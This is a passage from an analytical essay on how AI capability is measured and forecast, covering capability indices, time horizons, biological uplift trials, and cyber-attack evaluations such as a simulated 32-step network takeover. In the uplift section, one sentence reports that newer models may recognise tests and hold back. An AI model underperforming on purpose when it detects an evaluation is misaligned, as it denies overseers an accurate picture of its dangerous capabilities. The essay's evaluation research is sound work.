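A forecast can also lose precision when it is converted from one scale to another. The estimate of 0.55 units a year has a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67, so after three years the two ends are 0.66 units apart, a little more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues converted their forecast for October 2028 into a time horizon, they got 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is more than 11 times the bottom because the conversion is exponential, which magnifies a moderate uncertainty about C.

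### The missing y-axis

Lewis argues that neither Epoch's graph nor METR's shows how fast AI capability is growing. A claim that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" requires an interval scale for the vertical axis, and he thinks no existing measure provides one. In his view, the two graphs are essentially the same except that their axes are stretched differently.

Lewis's sharpest example is METR's time horizon estimates for two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which were 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one upgrade would have added 426 minutes, more than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Lewis admits the example is somewhat unfair, since Opus 4.6 was above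 the trend and its estimate is very uncertain. But a quantity that doubles every few months gains as much in each doubling as it had gained in all the time before, so less extreme versions of the problem will keep appearing.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in AI time horizons may come more from people than from AI. The time someone needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A schoolchild might need a thousand times as long as a mathematician to solve a hard problem, though few would call the mathematician a thousand times as able. If time grows with difficulty in this way, steady gains in a model's skill would appear as exponential gains in its time horizon. This fits psychologists' finding that completion times tend to have a long-tailed distribution, which becomes symmetrical when they take logarithms. It doesn't prove that the logarithm is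 the right scale for capability, and Lewis doesn't claim that it does. Someone who cares about the cost of labour may reasonably prefer hours, since employers pay by the hour.

The human times also depend on who does the tasks. On tasks taken from the maintenance of METR's own code, its staff were about ten times as fast as the outside programmers. If everyone had taken ten times as long, every horizon would be ten times longer, but the doubling time would be the same. Models would reach a given horizon, such as a month of work, about 13 months earlier if horizons double every four months. Forecasts of the doubling time are therefore more reliable than forecasts of when models will reach a given horizon.

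The problem mostly disappears for Elo ratings, because being good at chess largely consists of winning games. A model that beats another on 99.9% of coding problems has odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favor, but it isn't obviously a thousand times better at writing software. Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only how well models answer the test items. A developer would still have to show that the distances between models on the scale also hold for a task such as breaking into networks.

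Epoch AI accepts part of this in its FAQ, where it says that index values mean nothing by themselves and that other things people care about need not increase in proportion to the index. When the index launched, for instance, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. But Epoch AI maintains that the scale is linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in the slope of the trend means faster or slower progress.

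This last claim needs more support than Epoch gives it. The intervals are equal only if the logistic curve is right for every benchmark, and researchers could check impressiveness by asking people. The limited informal evidence doesn't support Epoch's claim. Ho and colleagues found that the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 may have been only half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although the later step impressed many users less. They suggest that the several good models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable because few benchmarks cover them. Lewis thinks the simplest explanation is that the intervals are artefacts of the equation.

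METR mostly replies that people expect too much from its chart. According to Lewis, it has repeatedly warned that success on its fairly tidy software tasks doesn't translate directly into success at other work. He answers that readers who accept this warning still conclude that AI is "on an exponential", and that this conclusion depends on the curve's shape as well as its height. One reader of his essay wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him.

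Lewis prefers specific questions with their own units, and economic figures when the question is about AI in general. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another essay on the forum, similarly recommends tracking particular milestones or comparing samples of models' output. A trend in money isn't necessarily reliable, even though money has a true zero and equal units. The same reader pointed out that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

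### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Both measures show AI progress getting faster in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best models' scores on the index and found that the yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units after April 2024. They noted that METR had found a similar change at about the same time, when the doubling time of its horizon fell from seven months to four. Agreement between two measures would normally be good evidence that progress sped up, especially since reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became common soon afterwards.

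The statistical test is prone to false alarms, however. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the speed never changed. Ho and colleagues recommend the test only for flagging changes that deserve a closer look. The measured increase of 1.95 times fell just short of their threshold of 2.

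Lewis raises a different worry, that the tests may have changed along with the models. Designers build benchmarks to tell current models apart, and from 2024 they produced many new ones in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. He found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. If the new tests turn small differences in capability into larger differences in score than the old tests would have, steady progress could look like acceleration. The item response equation can in principle separate steeper tests from faster progress, but only on the assumption that all benchmarks have the same shape of curve.

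He thinks METR's data may contain the same distortion. Its easiest tasks are single steps, such as recalling programming syntax, and its longer tasks require many steps in a row. If a model's reliability at each step rises from 95% to 98%, its score rises by 3 percentage points on a one-step task, but from 36% to 67% on a task with 20 independent steps. METR's scores start rising faster at about the point where models finish the single-step tasks and begin to succeed on longer ones.

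Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it had failed lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%, which suggests that one curve doesn't fit both kinds of task. Without those occasional failures, the fitted curve is steeper and drops below 50% at a shorter task length. A measure of ability shouldn't fall when a model does better, though this flaw may be small for most models.

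Lewis's explanation is, as he says, far from conclusive. The equation would also give steeper slopes if the tests had become sharper and model progress had truly sped up. Older tests could have shallow slopes only because most models in the data score near the top. In its own cross-checks, Epoch found the acceleration again in a subset of mathematics benchmarks but not in WeirdML. Lewis didn't refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks alone because he expected the smaller samples to be too noisy to settle anything. For now, the agreement between Epoch and METR is weaker evidence than it looks, since both may have switched to reasoning tests when reasoning models arrived.

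### The top of the range

METR's estimates spread out when a model solves some of the longest tasks, because little in the data then rules out a much longer fitted horizon. On an ordinary benchmark, by contrast, scores bunch up just below 100% as models approach the hardest items. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent pace. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

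The estimates for later models are less reliable. In June 2026 METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours) and called none of them robust. The longest tasks in the suite that Lee described in April took people about 30 hours, so the two higher values depend on how the curve continues beyond those tasks. At four months per doubling, the lowest and highest values are more than 18 months of progress apart, enough to put the model either behind the trend or far ahead of it.

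Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. Lee calculates that paying one person METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour to do one 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and many good programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. Epoch's index can add new benchmarks more cheaply, but it also has trouble with the hardest ones. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks, because nearly all the models scored close to zero on them and it is hard to tell from such scores where the curve will begin to rise.

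### Scales anchored outside the models

In a standard item response model, the estimates of test difficulty and AI ability both depend on which AI models and tests are in the data. Epoch warns that a model's index score may change when new results for other models are added. Some researchers want scales that stay fixed when the set of models changes.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a way to rate questions before any model answers them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for what a task demands, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and other features that make a question harder, such as length. Each rubric has levels from 0 to "5 or above", with sample questions for every level. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then plotted how often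 each of 15 language models succeeded at each level of demand, and used the curve to estimate the model's ability on that scale.

The result is a profile instead of a single score. Suppose a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question requires levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, and the profile shows that this is because its second ability is too low. An average score doesn't show which questions a system will fail or why. For example, DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but we can't tell from that figure which problem it would miss.

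Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the demand levels whether a model would answer an individual question correctly. It did better than methods that use the question's text without rating its demands, and its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data. This evidence is useful to forecasters because dangerous tasks are usually untested. But the researchers had already run the models on other questions, so the results don't show that anyone can forecast the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.

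How evenly a rubric's levels are spaced depends on how the rubric is written. Zhou and colleagues intended each level to be achievable by about a tenth as many people as the level below. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this against real people. They define the level of a question as L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, a question that 1 person in 100 can answer is at level 2.

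No one has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate p from the results of school and reasoning tests and a description of the people who took them. To test this method, they gave the models the success rates of one group, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate the rates for all participants, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and their correlation with the true rates was between 0.92 and 0.98.

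On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the average error was 12 to 16 points and the correlation only about 0.5 to 0.7. The group's own unadjusted success rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so by this measure the language models made the estimates worse. It is also much easier to use one group's results to estimate success rates for everyone who took the test than to use test-takers' results to estimate them for the whole world.

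With that caution, the estimated values of B were far from a uniform 10. They were about 32 for the volume of material in a question, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. Going up two levels would therefore make success about 1,000 times rarer for volume and 26 times rarer for knowledge, and would hardly change it for comprehension. A model at level 4 in both comprehension and knowledge isn't equally exceptional in both, and averaging its levels would combine different units. Romero and colleagues propose using these estimates to correct the scales.

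A corrected scale would measure how rare a skill is among people rather than how much of it someone has, and rarity may be more useful for assessing misuse. If 1 person in 10,000 can do some harmful task unaided, about 800,000 people worldwide can do it, and an AI system that brings it within reach of 1 in 100 raises the number to 80 million. The human data that Romero and colleagues used come from general tests of reasoning and school subjects, so they do not yet show how rare it is to be able to grow a virus or break into a well-defended network.

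## Measuring biological uplift

Uplift is the difference between two groups' success rates, so researchers can measure it without a scale of capability. But the result depends on the participants, the comparison group's resources, the task and the date, as well as the AI system.

In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with access to AI were 13.5 percentage points more likely to succeed at growing human cells than those without it. Among those who attended nearly every session, the difference was 17.2 points. But on the trial's three main tasks combined, the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

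The choice of comparison matters as much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the biology thresholds of three AI companies. OpenAI's "High" threshold compares a novice with the model to a novice with the tools available in 2021. The laboratory trial instead used the internet of 2025 as its baseline, and its organisers had to block even the AI summaries in search engines.

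### Question sets and written plans

Question sets are the easiest evidence to collect but the furthest from the outcome of concern, because nobody uses the answers to do anything. According to a 2026 article for METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. GPT-5.5 later scored about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts score about 22% (Anterola and colleagues). Batalis compares moving from such tests to real use with moving a cancer drug from a dish, where it kills the cells, to an animal, where it fails because it never reaches the tumour.

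The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. On open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs averaged 38%, and models rose from roughly 23% (about 40% below them) to 61% (about 60% above them). On biology questions about failed experiments, experts averaged 44%, and the best models scored almost 90% above them. A perfect score would be only 127% above the experts, so this trend has to flatten soon however good the models become.

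AISI also asked models to write laboratory protocols and scored them on a ten-point rubric, where a score below 5 means the protocol lacks an essential component. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI checked some of these in a laboratory. AISI found that a model multiplies non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 10% of non-experts would succeed using only the internet, that interval means between 24% and 47% would succeed with the model.

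Planning trials also involve people, but the participants only write a plan. Gupta and colleagues describe an early RAND trial in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without language models available in summer 2023. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability. Anthropic later gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers.

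Those trials produced the multiples of 2.53 and 1.70 that Gupta and colleagues list. In a separate series, Anthropic compared scores for written protocols and set a threshold of 2 in advance. Anterola and colleagues report multiples of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors.

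Anthropic gave no confidence intervals and the samples were small, so the apparent climb towards the bar and the dip after it may be noise. Suppose nine people with AI average 60 points and nine without it average 30, and individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20. The multiple is 2, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.3. With an interval that wide, nobody could tell 1.82 from 1.97, or either of them from the bar. Anterola and colleagues add that newer models sometimes recognise tests, so Opus 4.6 may have held back.

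### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to measuring the outcome of concern. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

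The participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks made up a "core sequence" that models the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. For these, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

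Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. Its lead was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

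So few people finished that the main comparison had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. A trial of this size would have had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of completing the sequence, and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. The researchers therefore combined the five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

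### What a forecaster can say from the interval

A forecaster can say that mid-2025 models probably helped novices like these somewhat with a typical task. The models may have doubled the chance of success and are unlikely to have tripled it, but the forecaster can't rule out that they slightly reduced it. This estimates the size of the effect without requiring anyone to measure the models' capability.

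The trial rules out the predicted difference between the groups' completion rates but not the predicted ratio. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence, a gap of 15 percentage points and a ratio of 2.25. Given the actual counts, the gain from AI was at most about 7 points, so the predicted gap was too large. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the predicted ratio. When hardly anyone succeeds, even a large multiple adds few successful people, so a trial needs many more participants to estimate the ratio precisely.

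The estimate of 1.42 also can't apply to every task. Since 55% of the internet group grew cells, AI could have multiplied that rate by no more than 1.8. The trial doesn't cover a whole project either. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, and participants did not have to carry out the steps in one continuous process.

The age of the models further limits the estimate. The interval covers chance variation between participants and differences between tasks, but no calculation on the 2025 data could cover improvements in AI since then. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. The estimate is therefore a historical baseline, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

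Measuring a trend requires at least one more trial. By autumn 2026 nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with that year's models, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence about physical work. The co-author writing for METR recommends running about two trials a year. The first cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading set of biology questions, but it also took four people more than a year. If a second trial were as imprecise as the first, its multiple would have to reach about 3.5 to show with confidence that the effect had grown since 2025.

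### Whether a multiple is a ratio of danger

The published multiples look like points on one scale:

| What the researchers compared | Multiple | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of writing a feasible protocol (AISI) | 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) | Non-experts |
| Accuracy on biology tasks done at a computer (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*) | 4.16 | Novices |
| Rubric scores for acquisition plans (Anthropic) | 2.53 and 1.70 | 8 to 10 per group |
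| Rubric scores for protocols (Anthropic) | 1.82 and 1.97 | Small groups |
| Success at a typical laboratory task (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 153 novices |

The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital work than with physical work, and the results in the table are consistent with that. However, the rows use different measures (odds, accuracy, points and success rates), so the size of the gap between any two rows means little.

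Rubric multiples are the hardest to connect to danger, because designers can change them by adding easy items. On a rubric like AISI's, where a protocol scoring below 5 can't work, a model that raises scores from 2 to 4 has a multiple of 2 but gives no one a usable protocol. A model that raises scores from 4 to 6 has a multiple of only 1.5 but helps an attacker far more.

A ratio of success rates is a better measure. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of producing a workable plan and then a 1% chance of carrying it out, or 0.4% overall. If AI doubles the first chance and leaves the second unchanged, the overall chance also doubles, to 0.8%. That is an increase of only 0.4 percentage points, which fits Anterola and colleagues' argument that even very large gains in planning may not substantially raise the chance of a successful attack while the physical stages remain so difficult. But the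 doubling would matter if thousands of people tried.

The danger also depends on who would attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. This would follow, for example, if novices accounted for a quarter of the risk. If the risk from novices grew fivefold and the risk from everyone else stayed the same, the total would be 5 × 0.25 + 0.75 = 2 times the original. If novices accounted for a twentieth of the risk, the same uplift would raise the total by only 20%.

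### Two explanations for the gap

AI models were beating most virologists on written questions at about the time they failed to help more novices complete the trial's core sequence. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practising or watching someone else. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group's belief that the models were helping declined. Novices may also be unable to spot a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question, whereas experts write most benchmark questions in technical language. If this explanation is right, test scores overstate the danger from novices and will continue to do so as the scores rise.

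The other explanation is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice and novices used them badly, in which case the trial understates what later models can do. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method, which they could do entirely at a computer.

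The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them produced the right DNA. But many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had chosen both the right pieces and the right method by their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that these models handle poorly written questions better.

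The pattern across tasks favours this second explanation, at least for DNA assembly. AI helped most with growing cells, which depends on careful handling and judging cells by eye. It should have helped least there if tacit knowledge had been the main obstacle. It made no clear difference to DNA assembly, which begins with a problem that a good model should be able to solve. The comparison is imperfect because so many people succeeded at growing cells that an effect was easier to detect there.

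AISI's internal studies provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They found that novices with access to a model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But AISI gives no figures for a comparison group, and more motivated participants may have both used the model more and worked harder at the tasks. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use of AI and success at growing cells.

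The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. If bad advice was the main problem, the gain should be largest in DNA assembly. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly in 2025 were likely more able. If tacit knowledge was the main problem, better advice would mostly mean that more people reach the bench and fail there.

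Tests of 2026 models that involved no human participants are consistent with both possibilities. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points at which a real laboratory had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. A novice would struggle to supply such hints. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, ran each agent only once per task. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another 100 tasks. It uses raw laboratory data because figures chosen for scientific papers can hide the ambiguity of everyday results.

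### How Anthropic decides between CB-1 and CB-2

Developers can't wait for the next laboratory trial before releasing a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

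Anthropic first applied CB-1, provisionally, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as "High" while stating that it lacked definitive evidence. Which models are listed at these levels therefore depends partly on how cautious each company was. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that the wording of CB-1 made it hard to be confident whether a given model meets it.

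CB-2 decisions combine test scores with expert judgement. Claude Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on a biological sequence design task, which Anthropic regarded as an early indicator, necessary for CB-2 but not sufficient. Anthropic also had people write plans with the model's help, and no plan was "both highly uplifted and likely to succeed". It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists automated CB-2 tests on designing RNA sequences and predicting how engineered virus shells behave.

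As models improved, the judgement became harder. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed. In September it again decided against CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's outside review found that this decision depended mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts worked with the model. The model fell short in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May. Anthropic treated the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, according to the company's Transparency Hub.

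Forecasters can't simply extrapolate from these verdicts, partly because Anthropic has changed the definition of CB-2. In April 2026, CB-2 meant significantly helping threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the policy, reports that the next version requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing those specialists sounds considerably harder than significantly helping a team that already has expert support, so an April forecast of when a Claude model would reach CB-2 may have been about a different threshold.

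A laboratory trial with experts would give CB-2 a firmer basis but would be much harder to run than the trial with novices. The co-author writing for METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit, success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and studying such work requires tighter oversight. Anterola and colleagues, who tried and failed to derive a numerical biology threshold, also want more studies of experts, because so many existing tests measure help to novices.

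## Measuring and forecasting cyber capability

Cyber skill is cheaper to test than biological uplift, because a computer can check whether an AI system has broken into a simulated network. Evaluators can test one model after another without recruiting novices or running a laboratory, so they have enough results to fit trends. AISI's trend for cyber tasks has changed repeatedly since late 2025, partly because models improved and partly because of how AISI measures their performance.

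### The cyber time horizon

AISI tracks progress with a cyber time horizon, adapted from METR's time horizon for software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes self-contained tasks that each require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI assigns every task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

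That limit is low, as AISI acknowledges. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them at all.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. By May it had tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends". AISI could not yet tell whether the two models belonged to a new trend.

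Differences in doubling time change forecasts substantially. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, which is 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and 5.9 for 4.7 months. Starting from one hour, the horizon reaches 8 hours after two years on the slower trend and 34 hours on the faster one.

The first two estimates cover different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. In the report that gave the 8-month figure, AISI described growth from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, and called 8 months an estimated upper bound. The 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If growth sped up at that point, it would produce both figures.

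AISI had almost no tasks hard enough to show where the horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 end, the same problem METR ran into. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

### Failed forecast, faster trend or unstable scale

AISI wrote that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction", and its earlier report included a similar warning, so it made no forecast that could fail. But AISI publishes these trends to help governments prepare, and anyone who had extended the 4.7-month doubling trend into spring 2026 would have underestimated cyber capabilities. AISI had tested the trend by refitting it with one model left out at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The test shows that no single past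 model determined the slope, but it doesn't measure how far the next model might land from the line, which a forecaster needs to know.

If the trend has truly become faster, later models should stay on a steeper line when AISI keeps the tasks and token limit the same. Some evidence suggests they do. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, a later AISI analysis found a doubling time of 67 to 91 days (about 2 to 3 months) at the old limit of 2.5 million tokens, well under 4.7 months. However, the analysis covered only models released over the past year, so its estimate is based on few models.

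The same analysis gives the best evidence that the scale is unstable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the trend is about 60% steeper when AISI allows 50 million tokens per task. The Decoder gives this as a doubling every 40 to 50 days. The higher limit raises the frontier time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 2-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the May results, in which GPT-5.5 nearly always solved tasks of 8 hours or more under the same lower limit. A difference in how AISI fitted the two sets of curves may explain this.

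The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, close to AISI's February figure. But GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. That is 1.8 doublings, so a fivefold increase in the token budget lengthened the horizon as much as about ten months of progress at that rate.

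The token limit has such a large effect because longer tasks require more tokens. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A fixed limit therefore stops models on the longest tasks first. Under a fixed limit, a model's horizon can rise because the model can solve harder problems or because it solves the same problems with fewer tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of improvement in AISI's cyber tasks.

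Progress on AISI's tasks probably did accelerate, since the doubling time is shorter than 4.7 months at both token limits, but nobody can give a reliable rate. Over the next 4.7 months, the horizon would double under the old trend, while doubling every 67 to 91 days would multiply it by 3 to 4.4. A suite whose longest tasks are 12 hours long can't distinguish these predictions for a model that already solves those tasks. To test the faster trend properly, AISI would need longer tasks and a prediction written down before the next model arrives.

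### The 32-step attack

Real attackers have to combine many skills over a long period, which short tasks don't test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The network has no active defenders, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms.

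In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10. It is tempting to conclude that the model had become twice as good, but ten attempts leave a wide range of possible success rates:

| Version | Finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
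| Newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

If both versions had the same true rate, a gap of at least this size would occur about 37% of the time. AISI would need roughly 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. In samples this small, a single success also changes the apparent success rate too much. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gave GPT-5.5's result as 2 of 10, while AISI's May article gave it as 3 of 10, a rate 50% higher.

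The results support the claim that both versions can sometimes finish the attack. The newer version also solved a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the earlier version had failed to complete it. This suggests that the newer version is better, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Steps completed and attacks finished

Counting completed steps distinguishes between models that would all score zero on a pass-fail test. Before April, no model had finished The Last Ones, but stronger models completed more steps than weaker ones.

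An average number of steps can mislead, though. The earlier version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three finished attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the gain therefore came from the finished attempts.

The steps also aren't equal units. The last few may matter most to an attacker who needs full control of the network, but one who only wants to steal some passwords may not need them.

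A simple model connects the two measures. If an attack has n independent steps and the AI system fails each with probability ε, it finishes the attack with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 32 steps, a 30% chance of finishing corresponds to an error rate of 3.7% per step, and a 60% chance to 1.6%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that, at a fixed success rate, the number of steps a system can complete is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles that number.

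The Last Ones doesn't fit this model very well. If its steps were equally difficult and independent, an AI with a 30% chance of finishing would get through about 18 steps on average before failing or finishing, and only about 12 in failed attempts. Mythos Preview got further than that in its failed attempts, probably because the steps differ in difficulty and an AI can recover from some mistakes. So a forecaster can't convert an average number of steps into a chance of finishing without knowing where AI models get stuck.

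Both measures depend on the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues analysed runs of up to 100 million tokens, partly using earlier data from Folkerts and colleagues (2026). Three of the five models were still completing more steps as they approached that limit. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 after few steps and the newer version of Mythos Preview after many. No model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

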